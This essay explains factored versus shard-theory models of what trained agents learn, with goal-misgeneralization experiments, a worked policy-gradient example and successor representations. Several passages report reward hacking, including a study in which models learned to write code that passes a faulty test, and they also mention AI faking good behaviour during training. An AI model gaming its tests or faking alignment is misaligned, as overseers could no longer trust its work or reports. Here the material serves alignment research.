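# Contextually activated heuristics: a model of agents whose values and skills do not separate

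## Two models of what a trained agent has learned

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person or a game-playing program. There are two common ways to describe what an agent has learned. In the factored model, the agent learns a goal and, separately, a general ability that could serve other goals. In the bundled model, the agent learns many heuristics. Each heuristic is a computation that pushes behaviour in a certain direction when its trigger is present, and it contains both a motive and the skill that serves it. How strongly a heuristic acts depends on how closely the present situation resembles those in which the agent learned it. This dependence is called contextual activation.

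Both models can explain why an agent does well in the surroundings where it learned. They differ on what it will do elsewhere, and on whether anyone could change what it pursues while leaving its skills intact.

### An agent that fetches cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The network took in a picture of the maze and output a move. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, and here the network's numerical weights encoded that rule. An untrained network moves the mouse more or less at random. When the mouse reaches the cheese by chance, the training program issues a reward, a number that scores what just happened, and adjusts the weights to make the computations that led there more likely to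 run again in similar situations. Over many mazes, this adjustment, called reinforcement, produces a network that can solve mazes it has never seen.

The walls differed between training mazes, but the cheese was always in the top-right corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" always earned the same reward. The experimenters then placed the cheese at random. This was a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it now meets. The mouse ran to the top-right corner and ignored the cheese, though later work on similar networks has complicated this result.

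### The factored model

It is natural to describe the mouse in two parts: there is something it is after, and it knows its way through mazes. The factored model turns this into a formula:

policy = planner(world model, goal)

The world model predicts consequences, such as where a step to the left leads. The goal ranks outcomes. The planner uses the world model to predict the outcome of each possible course of action, then selects the one whose outcome ranks highest. *Orthogonality is expensive* (Millidge, 2023) gives the clearest statement of the idea that an engineer can replace any of these components in a fully factored agent without disturbing the rest. If an engineer replaces the mouse's goal "reach the cheese" with "reach the exit", the mouse uses the same knowledge of mazes to head for the exit.

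This claim is stronger than it may seem, because the formula describes a finished agent that could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. In a revised version of the essay, Millidge calls this orthogonality at runtime and distinguishes it from orthogonality in design, which means that engineers could build an agent around any goal they like. Someone can doubt that trained networks are orthogonal at runtime and still accept that a capable agent could have almost any goal.

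Some programs do separate values from skills. A conventional chess engine searches through sequences of moves, using the rules of chess as its world model, and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. Reversing the sign of every score would make the same search look for ways to lose. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, an agent whose components are learned. One model estimates the current state from past observations and actions, a transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model predicts the reward in a given state. At each step, PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, traces each one forward with the transition model, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the totals to refine its candidates. If the reward model has learned a robust representation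 of desirable outcomes, Ngo and colleagues count those outcomes as PlaNet's goals.

### Two ways to fail

If an agent's goal and ability are separate, a distribution shift can damage one without damaging the other. For a mouse in a maze where the cheese is in a new place, there are four possibilities: the mouse keeps both its goal and its ability, only the goal, only the ability, or neither.

| | The goal carries over | The goal does not carry over |
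|---|---|---|
| **The ability carries over** | The mouse finds the cheese wherever it lies: intended behaviour | The mouse runs efficiently to the top-right corner and passes the cheese by: goal misgeneralization |
| **The ability does not carry over** | The mouse is after the cheese but gets stuck: capability failure | The mouse is after something else and gets stuck: capability failure |

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. If the agent instead behaves incompetently and serves no goal well, it is a capability failure.

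Both cells in the bottom row have the same name because a mouse that blunders about gives an observer little evidence of its goal. An observer can distinguish the two cases only by knowing the goal in some other way. For example, engineers who wrote a robot's reward function by hand know what its planner is searching for, even on an unfamiliar task where the search finds no good sequence of movements.

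Telling competent pursuit of the wrong thing from mere malfunction takes some care too. Langosco and colleagues do it by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes through its environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

In the upper line R runs over possible goals, in the lower one d runs over fixed policies treated as mechanisms, and η is the weight of each goal or mechanism before any behaviour is observed. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment while p_agent(τ) exceeds p_device(τ) on average. In a small grid where every accessible square was a possible goal, a policy that reliably went to its target's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random once off it. The calculation was feasible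 because the grid was tiny, but for large environments the sums become intractable, and it is hard to say what weights the possible goals should have.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser definition that applies to any learning system. In its terms, a system is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system already does the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal.

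Their main illustration shows both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, it was often accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles but kept following the bot and incurring penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward.

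Both definitions describe goal misgeneralization in terms of behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that the system need not contain any internal representation of a goal. The term came from treating goals and abilities as separate, but an agent with no separable goal can also misgeneralize in this sense.

### Why people use the factored model

The main attraction of modelling a trained agent as pursuing a goal is that someone who knows the goal, and roughly what the agent knows, can predict its behaviour in many situations without tracing its computations. Economists treat firms this way, and most people treat one another this way. It also works very well for chess engines. A player who can't follow an engine's search can still predict that it will take a free queen, unless taking it loses the game.

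The model also lets researchers study the two kinds of failure separately, which is useful because fixing one can make the other worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. A better transition model will probably reduce capability failure, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, better prediction makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing. The two kinds of failure also differ in the harm they do. In the sphere experiment, an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that competently followed the anti-expert scored well below zero.

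A similar division is in current use for language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same question many times, usually 30 or more, and split their error into two terms:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that recurs across attempts, which they read as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. Variance is the error that changes between attempts, which they read as incoherence. In the models they tested, all from 2025, the share of error due to variance rose as the reasoning got longer. But bias and variance correspond only loosely to goal misgeneralization and capability failure. A model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times may have a wrong goal, or it may lack a fact.

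### The bundled model

Suppose instead that reinforcement has given the mouse's network a collection of movement habits and nothing like a planner. One computation pushes the mouse into corridors that open upwards or to the right. Another pushes it towards cheese that is a few clear steps away. A third turns it round at dead ends. In the training mazes, these all helped bring the mouse to the same square, so an observer would have said that it had a goal. In a new maze, only some of the habits are triggered and some of these conflict, so the mouse's behaviour is the combined effect of whichever habits are active.

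Mallen and Shlegeris give a compact example of such a heuristic in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). A robot follows roughly this rule: if the trash detector fires near the centre of the visual field, grab the trash with motor routine number 642. The rule combines a trigger, a push towards an outcome and the know-how for reaching it. Heuristics bundled in this way can still share parts, since other rules may use the same motor routine. But the robot has no single representation of "wants trash picked up" that the rest of its machinery consults, so nobody could isolate that goal, or replace it with "wants flowers watered" and expect the robot to water flowers competently.

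The best-known version of the bundled model is shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed as an account of human values and extended to AI. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope defend a more radical position, which they call goal reductionism. In their view, an AI learns a set of contextually activated heuristics, and people attribute goals to it as a way of sorting the resulting behaviour. Someone who accepts the bundled model can instead hold that each heuristic contains a real but local motive, and deny only that these motives add up to a single goal located in one place.

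They also argue that a system with a part labelled "goal" need not behave as the label suggests. They imagine hospital software in which a language model drafts many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice suit, and the software picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough drafts, they expect the winners to be plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than cunning schemes to keep the hospital out of court. A defender of the factored model could reply that the software does have a goal, a low score from the classifier, and pursues it effectively. That seems right, but it means that finding the part that ranks the options is not enough to know what the whole system will bring about.

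### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, draws the same contrast in different terms. An agent with "clean" goal-directedness has a goal slot and a goal-pursuing engine, and changing the goal in the slot smoothly redirects the engine. In an agent with "messy" goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from "a tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics, impulses, desires", which makes it hard to say which parts are final goals, which are means, and which are beliefs or skills.

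Two imaginary applicants for a job on a factory farm illustrate how values and skills might be entangled in people. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal-welfare causes. Fred is indifferent to animals and to the money, but enjoys doing the work efficiently. They are equally intelligent and fit. If a person were a goal plus a general ability, Bob should do the job about as well as Fred. Carlsmith guesses that Bob would do it worse, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals and what he notices, as well as what he is working for. Carlsmith does not press the example far, since spies serve for years in governments they despise and many people do good work purely for the pay.

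Carlsmith also says he does not find the distinction fully clear. All computation, including that of the tidiest planner, consists of smaller computations that do not look goal-directed individually, so any agent can look messy if examined closely enough. He also uses the word "sphex-ish", after a genus of digger wasp often cited as an example of rigid behaviour. A system is sphex-ish to the extent that its apparent pursuit of a goal breaks down when its circumstances change a little. Carlsmith regards sphex-ishness as closely related to messiness, but they are not quite the same. An agent whose values and skills do not separate might still appear to pursue a goal across a wide range of circumstances if it had enough heuristics.

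### A range between the two

Carlsmith treats sphex-ishness as a matter of degree and puts people somewhere in the middle. A person can reason out a decent first attempt at an unfamiliar task, which requires an engine that works on many goals. But the same person may also grab a cookie when walking past the jar, without first deciding to.

Millidge explains why agents would end up at different points. A fully factored agent has to learn and keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal, in case it needs that information for another goal, and planning afresh at every step takes a great deal of computation. Storing the results of planning as ready responses requires less information and computation, but makes the agent less flexible. That is a good trade-off for an agent with one task or a few similar ones. Carlsmith gives the example of a bond trader with well-trained instincts,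 who will often outperform a colleague who reasons out every trade. The same instincts would misfire in cryptocurrency. On this view, the fully factored agent is one end of a trade-off, and there is no reason to treat it as the default.

Where a given agent lies between the two models may depend on which part of it one examines. Langosco and colleagues trained another network on the game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. The training method produces an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the experimenters made that wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic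 would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Some researchers doubt that the question has an objective answer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts behavioural approaches, which credit a system with goals whenever doing so helps to predict it, with mechanistic ones, which look for goals as distinct internal states. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to score each agent on a scale from "bundled" to "factored". It matters less for narrower comparisons, because experimenters can still move the cheese, make it worthless, or alter one part of the network, and see which of the two models predicted the mouse's behaviour.

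## How reinforcement builds a motive and a skill together

The fullest account of how heuristics like the mouse's might form is about people. In 2022, Turner and Pope argued that human values grow out of simple rewards through ordinary learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates this with an example. When someone sees a friend smile, a reward circuit in the brain fires and strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such rewards, the person is lastingly drawn to the friend's company.

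Turner and Pope use "value" for any context-dependent influence on decisions, so a liking for doughnuts counts as a value. They make three assumptions about the brain. First, the local wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random, so the cortex has to learn nearly everything it does. Second, the brain constantly predicts what it will experience next and corrects its errors, which builds a world model. Third, innate reward circuits reinforce the thoughts and routines that led to reward.

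Engineers train many AI systems in roughly this way, so the account may apply to them too. Filan (2023), in an interview with Pope, describes shard theory as a perspective that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

### The baby and the juice pouch

Turner and Pope imagine a baby with an innate circuit that issues a reward when the baby tastes sugar while hungry. They offer the story as detailed speculation.

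At first the baby has almost no world model and cannot plan. It happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it, and the reward makes it more likely to do the same when a pouch is within reach. The baby has learned a reflex to move its arm towards a juice pouch when one is in the middle of its view. If the pouch is behind the baby, nothing triggers the reflex, and the baby acts as it would in a room without juice.

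Later, the baby starts to keep track of things it can't see. Suppose its world model places a juice pouch behind it, and the baby happens to turn round. It sees the pouch, grabs it by reflex as before, and tastes sugar. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so the heuristic begins to activate when the baby believes juice is behind it, even if it can't see any.

By this time, the baby has also learned to predict the effects of its own movements. This makes possible a more general heuristic of making whatever movement is likely to bring a pouch into view. Turner and Pope regard this as the beginning of planning. The heuristic requires little beyond the predictions the baby already makes, and it leads to reward often enough for reinforcement to strengthen it.

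The baby also acquires other inclinations, for example towards friendly adults. A baby that kept turning from the juice to the adult and back would reach neither, so reinforcement favours settling on one plan. Turner and Pope describe this settling as "bidding", in which each active shard makes a plan more or less likely to be chosen, depending on the outcome the world model predicts for it. The juice-shard bids for plans that end with the baby drinking juice. They guess that human planning is a greedy search, which extends a half-formed plan in whatever direction the shards currently favour, rather than exploring a large tree of possibilities as a chess engine does.

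Turner and Pope define a shard as the set of contextually activated computations that similar past reinforcement events have produced. The juice-shard therefore includes the early reflex, the habit of turning round and the later planning heuristics. Shards vary greatly in sophistication, but Turner and Pope think most are optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

### A worked example

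A much simpler learner shows how one change can strengthen a motive and a skill together. Suppose a mouse stands at a junction and can go left or right. It perceives two cues, the cheese (c) and the corner of the maze (k). A cue is positive if it lies to the right and negative if it lies to the left, and its size is how vividly the mouse perceives it. The policy multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results:

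z = w_c·c + w_k·k

The mouse then goes right with probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit of "go right". Both weights start at zero, so at first the mouse goes right half the time.

In every training maze, the cheese and the corner are both on the right, but the cheese is faint (c = 0.5) and the corner is plain to see (k = 1). Going right earns a reward of 1 and going left earns nothing. A policy-gradient method changes each weight in proportion to the reward multiplied by the effect of that weight on the log-probability of the move the mouse made. For a right turn, the effect is (1 − π)·c for the cheese weight and (1 − π)·k for the corner weight. The mouse turns right with probability π, so on average:

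change in (w_c, w_k) ∝ π(1 − π)·(c, k) = π(1 − π)·(0.5, 1)

The corner weight grows twice as fast as the cheese weight, although both cues predict the reward perfectly. The factor π(1 − π) starts at 0.25 and approaches zero as the mouse comes to turn right nearly every time, so learning slows.

Suppose training stops when π reaches 0.98. Then z is ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.89. Since w_k is twice w_c, z is also 0.5·w_c + 2·w_c, which gives w_c ≈ 1.56 and w_k ≈ 3.11. These weights determine what the mouse does when someone moves the cheese.

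| Cheese | Corner | z | Chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, on the right (c = 0.5) | On the right (k = 1) | 3.89 | 98% |
| Faint, on the left (c = −0.5) | On the right (k = 1) | 2.34 | 91% |
| Vivid, on the left (c = −3) | On the right (k = 1) | −1.56 | 17% |
| Faint, on the left (c = −0.5) | Not visible (k = 0) | −0.78 | 31% |

The mouse has an inclination towards both the corner and the cheese, and which one it follows depends on what it perceives. In the third case it usually abandons the corner for the cheese. An observer who saw only the second case would conclude that the mouse wanted the corner and didn't care about cheese.

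The weight w_c measures how much the mouse wants cheese. It is also the connection that turns the sight of cheese into a step towards the cheese. If an engineer set this weight to zero, the mouse would lose both the attraction and the response.

The strength of the attraction to cheese also depends on which other cues were present during training. Without the corner cue, the mouse would have needed a cheese weight of about 7.78 to go right 98% of the time, five times the weight it acquired. The corner cue made the mouse reliable early, so the updates became tiny before the cheese weight could grow much.

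A factored agent could make the same choices, so this example does not show that the bundled model is right. Its goal would assign values to the cheese and the corner in the ratio 1.56 to 3.11, and its planner would choose with some randomness. The two models would predict different behavior if the mouse had to turn left to reach cheese on its right. A planner with a map of the maze could find the detour, but the two weights can only push the mouse towards what it perceives.

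### Where a shard should be strongest

Turner and Pope expect a shard to have the most influence in situations like those where reinforcement built it up. Part of this follows from the update formula. Suppose the mouse could also perceive a sunflower, but none ever appeared in training. The sunflower cue would always be zero, so the average change in its weight would be zero.

They make the same point about people with an example about sunflowers. If someone claimed that tall sunflowers make people timid, shard theory couldn't explain why, because people have no history of being rewarded for timidity near sunflowers. It counts in the theory's favour that it can't explain every conceivable behaviour.

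Turner and Pope take their main examples from familiar human behaviour. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the same amount of money to save a child far away. Turner and Pope explain that people get most of their rewards for helping children when they help face to face, so seeing a child activates the inclination to help more strongly than merely knowing that a child is in danger.

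They also discuss shoppers who avoid the sweets aisle. This makes sense for a shopper who expects the sight of sweets to strengthen a currently weak inclination to buy them. An agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes would not need to avoid the aisle, since it could walk down it and buy nothing.

These explanations fit the facts, but Turner and Pope knew the facts before they proposed them. They say their belief that shards are strongest where they formed rests on intuitions about reinforcement learning, introspection and observed behaviour, and they mention theoretical arguments without giving them. They also report finding a pigeon experiment whose results seem to conflict with their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it.

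In the worked example, cheese had its greatest influence at c = −3, a value the mouse never met in training. In a policy this simple, a cue's influence grows with its vividness, whether or not the situation resembles the training mazes. A heuristic that peaks in familiar situations requires something more, such as a unit in the network that responds to faint cheese near a corner and to little else. Large networks can learn such units, but the update formula doesn't guarantee that they will. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a heuristic needs its trigger, but the claim that it acts most strongly where it formed needs evidence from the particular brain or network.

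### Why the baby should value juice and not reward

Turner and Pope expect the baby to come to want juice rather than the firing of its sugar circuit, even though that circuit provides the reward. The reward strengthens the computations that led the baby to the pouch. Those computations were about pouches, arms and turning around, and none had the form "do this because it will set off the sugar circuit".

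Suppose the baby grows up and someone offers to implant a wire that stimulates the circuit directly. The adult's world model correctly predicts that the wire would lead to drinking less juice, so the juice-shard weighs against the operation.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) extends the argument to AI. Turner argues that reward changes the agent, and that what the agent ends up wanting is a separate question. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximize reward, which can suggest that the trained agent wants reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. If a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the robot's routines for recognizing and collecting rubbish. The robot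 may later work out what the button does without being inclined to press it.

Turner argues that training favours seeking anything that always goes along with reward as strongly as it favours seeking reward itself. If the goal in a maze is also the only red object there, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. This is Turner's answer to the objection that training favours whichever agents get the most reward, and so will favour agents that want it.

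Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who wrote a critical summary of shard theory in December 2022, accepts this for narrow training but expects it to weaken as training becomes more varied. Tasks involving a maze, a sonnet and a heap of rubbish have little in common except that success earns reward, so an agent trained on all three would have fewer substitutes for reward to learn to pursue. Turner's essay also allows that a broad range of tasks might repeatedly reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task-specific heuristic is strengthened only in its own setting.

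The essay also has two later corrections that narrow its argument. The original version held that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods. The mouse is a counterexample. The first time it went right, both weights were zero, so neither cue affected its choice. The update still strengthened both weights, because larger weights would have made the right turn more likely.

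If a network contains a unit that becomes active when a move is about to earn reward, reinforcement can strengthen the connection from that unit to the move, even if the unit played no part in the agent's earlier choices. The agent could then learn to act on predictions of reward. The argument about juice therefore works best for learners that have no concept of reward when their first heuristics form, which is plausible for a baby or a small maze-solving network. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since acknowledged this and now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it by itself.

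The second correction, from 2023, limits the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model for planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. PlaNet, the planning agent described earlier, is a clear example because it is designed to maximize predicted reward.

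### Training on good answers and getting more cheating

If reinforcement strengthens the way an agent reaches an answer as well as the answer, then rewarding good answers could strengthen bad reasoning. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found an effect of this kind in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave language models coding problems that included an incorrect test, so a model could cheat by writing code specifically to pass that test. They gave a model an instruction that encouraged cheating and kept only the answers in which it had not cheated. They then trained models on those answers with the instruction removed.

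GPT-4o cheated more after this training, although none of the answers it trained on contained a cheat. About half of the reasoning included with those answers mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. GPT-4.1, which cheated often before training, cheated less afterward. But every model the researchers tried cheated more after this training than after training on the same kind of answers with the instruction left in.

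Turner considered the result a success for the view that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it. It is good evidence that training can strengthen a habit of thought even when the final answers don't express it. But the models wrote out their reasoning, and the training applied to that text directly. In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, one reader pointed out that a claim about reinforcing written reasoning is weaker than one about reinforcing a model's hidden computations. Training makes a given text more likely through whatever change to the network is easiest, which may not change the computation that originally produced the text.

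### How much of a skill belongs to a shard

The baby's first reflex is an extreme case of bundling. By the end of the story, though, the juice-shard can use a planner and a world model that it shares with every other shard. Turner and Pope deny that shards are little agents with their own world models. This leaves two ways to read the theory.

On the strong reading, each shard has its own skills. A baby that lost its juice-shard would also lose much of its ability to get juice, and no other shard could use that ability. On the weak reading, only the triggers and the bids are local. The weak reading can take the form of a formula:

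score(plan) = Σ_i a_i(situation)·b_i(predicted outcome)

Here b_i is how much shard i favours an outcome, and a_i is how active the present situation makes that shard. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score. If the activations never changed, the sum would rank outcomes in a fixed order, which is what "goal" means in the factored model. The weak reading is therefore close to the factored model, except that the goal varies with the situation. An engineer who could add a new term to the sum, such as a liking for watered flowers, could expect the planner to pursue it competently.

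Animal brains offer some support for each reading. In the lamprey, an eel-like fish, several brain regions are each responsible for one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing. Each region sends a bid to a central selector, and if the bid wins, the same region carries out the behaviour. That fits the strong reading. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), which tries to restate the theory in machine learning terms, notes that the brain seems to separate choosing an action from carrying it out. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, mostly do the choosing, while the motor cortex and other regions handle the movement. That is closer to the weak reading.

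The greedy search that Turner and Pope describe suggests that an agent's values and skills can separate to different degrees, depending partly on how much planning it does. A planner that could follow every plan to its end would need to know only that juice is good, but one that looks one or two steps ahead has to judge whether a half-formed plan, such as walking to the kitchen, is promising. If the juice-shard makes that judgement, it contains practical knowledge about getting juice that is of little use for anything else. The less the planner searches, the more of this knowledge the shard's bids must contain.

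### Objections to the theory

Chan mainly objects that there is no precise definition of a shard, nor any procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. Turner and Pope's definition depends on which computations count as distinct and which reinforcement events count as similar, and they specify neither.

The mouse has this problem. The same rewards produced its cheese weight and its corner weight, so by the definition both seem to belong to one shard. But when the cheese is on the left, the two weights steer the mouse in opposite directions. Turner and Pope accept that the parts of a shard need not all steer towards the same kind of future. This keeps the definition consistent, but someone who knows which shard is active may still not know what the agent will try to do.

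Turner has conceded that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake, since it doesn't yet make precise predictions. He went on to study a maze-solving network, partly to make the idea more exact. Another proposed procedure for finding shards is to record how each round of reinforcement changes a network's weights, then use a second network to break those changes down into a small number of recurring patterns, each of which would count as a shard. But large networks have so many weights that even storing enough of the changes would be difficult.

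*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* offers a testable interpretation of shards as fairly independent subnetworks, each of which promotes a certain behaviour and competes with the others to determine the output. A network might instead use most of its computation to interpret the situation and then produce a single response, or its parts might be too entangled to divide meaningfully into shards. The evidence was mixed when the essay appeared. The parts of one well-studied image classifier were closely intertwined, while language models seemed to contain more separable circuits. Almost nobody had examined large networks trained by policy gradients, which the theory is most directly about.

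In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that this account, when applied to people, makes the mind too much of a blank slate. Heritability measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in a trait among people is associated with genetic differences. Miller cites a review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, in which the average heritability was 0.49, and reports a figure of about 0.4 for political values. He argues that if people learned their values from a few crude rewards that everyone shares, these figures should be much lower and should fall with age as experience accumulates, whereas the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age.

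Pope replies that the theory never assumed that everyone has the same reward circuits. Throughout life, genes can make sugar, company or novelty more rewarding for one person than for another. Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain Turner and Pope drew on, makes a similar point in the discussion of *The heritability of human values*. He imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing but who never encounters any as a child. She becomes an authoritarian only as an adult, after she comes across the arguments. Heritability would then rise with age because people need time to find the ways of living that suit their innate rewards.

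These replies seem sufficient to show that values can be both heritable and learned. Heritability is also not well suited to settling the matter. In a commentary, Fuentes and Bird (2022) stress that it is a correlation and doesn't measure the relative contributions of nature and nurture.

Miller's second argument concerns how genes could shape values. Turner and Pope hold that the genome can't directly make people afraid of death, because each person learns the concept of death and stores it in brain cells whose location no gene could specify in advance. They conclude that genes must influence such values indirectly. Miller objects that the same reasoning would rule out the evolution of the spine or the retina. But the difficulty arises only when an innate circuit has to connect to something the brain has yet to learn, which growing a spine doesn't require.

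That still leaves a gap in the theory, because the indirect route could be complicated. Byrnes thinks the innate reward circuits are intricate, perhaps equivalent to thousands of lines of code, though still far simpler than the desires they produce. Turner and Pope admit they don't know how the brain produces the penalty someone feels after sending an embarrassing text message. If an elaborate innate circuit mostly explains embarrassment, then a theory of how rewards shape values explains only the later part of the process.

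People also acquire values by imitating others, absorbing a culture and thinking about morality. Someone can come to care about a distant war after reading a single article, with no obvious history of being rewarded for caring. Turner and Pope say they left these processes out. This is a large omission in an account of human values, but it matters less for an agent that learns only by trial and error.

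Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks most of shard theory's claims are at least roughly true but hardly any of the true ones are new. In Kulveit's view, researchers had already described most of them in work on prediction in the brain and on minds made of many parts, and the new vocabulary makes that work harder to find. AI also has precedents, such as the "options" that reinforcement learning researchers have studied since the 1990s, which are learned routines that a higher-level controller can switch on and off. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* compares the theory to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by conditioning, "except this time programming agents for which it is true".

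The criticism is fair about originality, but an old idea can still be correct. In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Oliver Daniels credits shard theory with drawing attention to messy heuristics and to the importance of the order in which an agent learns things. Daniels worries that disputes about novelty distract from the more interesting question of how much that order matters.

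In the worked example, the order of training could matter a great deal. Suppose the mouse first trains in mazes with no visible corner until it goes right 98% of the time. Its cheese weight is then 7.78 and its corner weight is zero. If it now moves to the original mazes, where both cues are on the right, it already succeeds nearly every time, so the corner weight grows very slowly. If faint cheese appears on the left soon after the move, this mouse goes right only about 2% of the time, compared with 91% for the mouse that saw both cues from the start.

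## What the two models predict when conditions change

The mouse with two weights made mistakes in new mazes because its weights didn't record why turning right had worked. Other learning agents store more of this information, so two agents can behave identically throughout training and then respond differently to the same change. Comparing a few simple agents shows which changes could distinguish the factored model from the bundled one.

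### Four ways to store what was learned

Suppose an agent starts each trip at a fork. The left passage leads to food in room A, and the right passage leads to water in room B. Eating is worth 1 to the agent and drinking 0.5. After enough trips, it goes left every time. Four agents that do this could have stored very different things, described here from the most bundled to the least.

The simplest stores a direct rule from situation to action, such as "go left at the fork". The mouse's two weights were such a rule, with probabilities instead of certainties. The rule contains nothing about food, water or their value.

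An agent with cached action values stores, for each situation s and action a, an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action. Here Q(fork, left) = 1 and Q(fork, right) = 0.5, and the agent takes the action with the higher value. This agent records how much better left is than right, but each value combines how good an outcome is with how likely the action is to produce it. A value of 0.5 could mean a guaranteed drink of water or an even chance of food.

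The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993), separates these two quantities. The agent stores a reward R(s′) for each state and a forecast M(s, a, s′) of how often it will be in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It multiplies them when it needs to choose:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ M(s, a, s′)·R(s′)

If eating and drinking count as states, then M(fork, left, eating) = 1 and M(fork, right, drinking) = 1. Going left is worth 1 × 1 and going right is worth 1 × 0.5, as before. The full definition weights a visit t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1, so later visits count for less. The examples here use γ = 1.

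*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines M as the visits to expect if the agent keeps following its current policy. This forecast depends on the agent's own habits, so it may be useless for an agent with different habits.

The factored model describes a planner. A planner stores a transition model that holds only single steps: left from the fork leads to A, right leads to B, A leads to eating, and B leads to drinking. It stores rewards separately and traces each route when it has to choose.

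### Three changes at the fork

First, suppose an experimenter feeds each agent elsewhere until it no longer values food, then puts it back at the fork. The agent with the direct rule goes left because its rule doesn't depend on food. The agent with cached values also goes left because Q(fork, left) is still 1. The other two agents set R(eating) to 0, recalculate, and go right on the next trip.

The agent with cached values can recover, but only by making the trip. If each trip moves the stored value a fifth of the way towards the reward just received, Q(fork, left) falls to 0.8 after one unrewarded trip and 0.512 after three. It drops below 0.5 on the fourth, and the agent then turns right. The direct rule may take longer. Under the update used for the mouse, every change was proportional to the reward, so an unrewarded trip leaves the rule as it was. Practical methods usually subtract the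 expected reward from the reward received, so that a trip that earns less than expected weakens the tendency that led to it.

Suppose instead that food is as good as ever, but the experimenter swaps the contents of the rooms. Without letting the agent walk there from the fork, the experimenter puts it in room A, where it finds water, and then in room B, where it finds food. The planner corrects two links in its transition model and goes right from the fork. The agent with the successor representation corrects its forecasts for the two rooms, but at the fork it still forecasts that going left leads to food, so it goes left. The direct rule and the cached values at the fork are also unchanged.

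This result depends on how the agent divides the world into states. If the successor agent had stored a reward for each room, with no separate states for eating and drinking, the visits would have changed R(A) to 0.5 and R(B) to 1, and the agent would have gone right at once. An observer who doesn't know what the agent treats as a state can't predict whether it will adapt.

Finally, suppose someone gives the agent the new goal of ringing a bell behind a side door in room B. The agent tried this door a few times early in training and then stopped. Neither the direct rule nor the cached values can take the new goal as an input, so agents that rely on them have to learn again by trial and error. The planner still has the side door in its transition model, so it goes straight to the bell.

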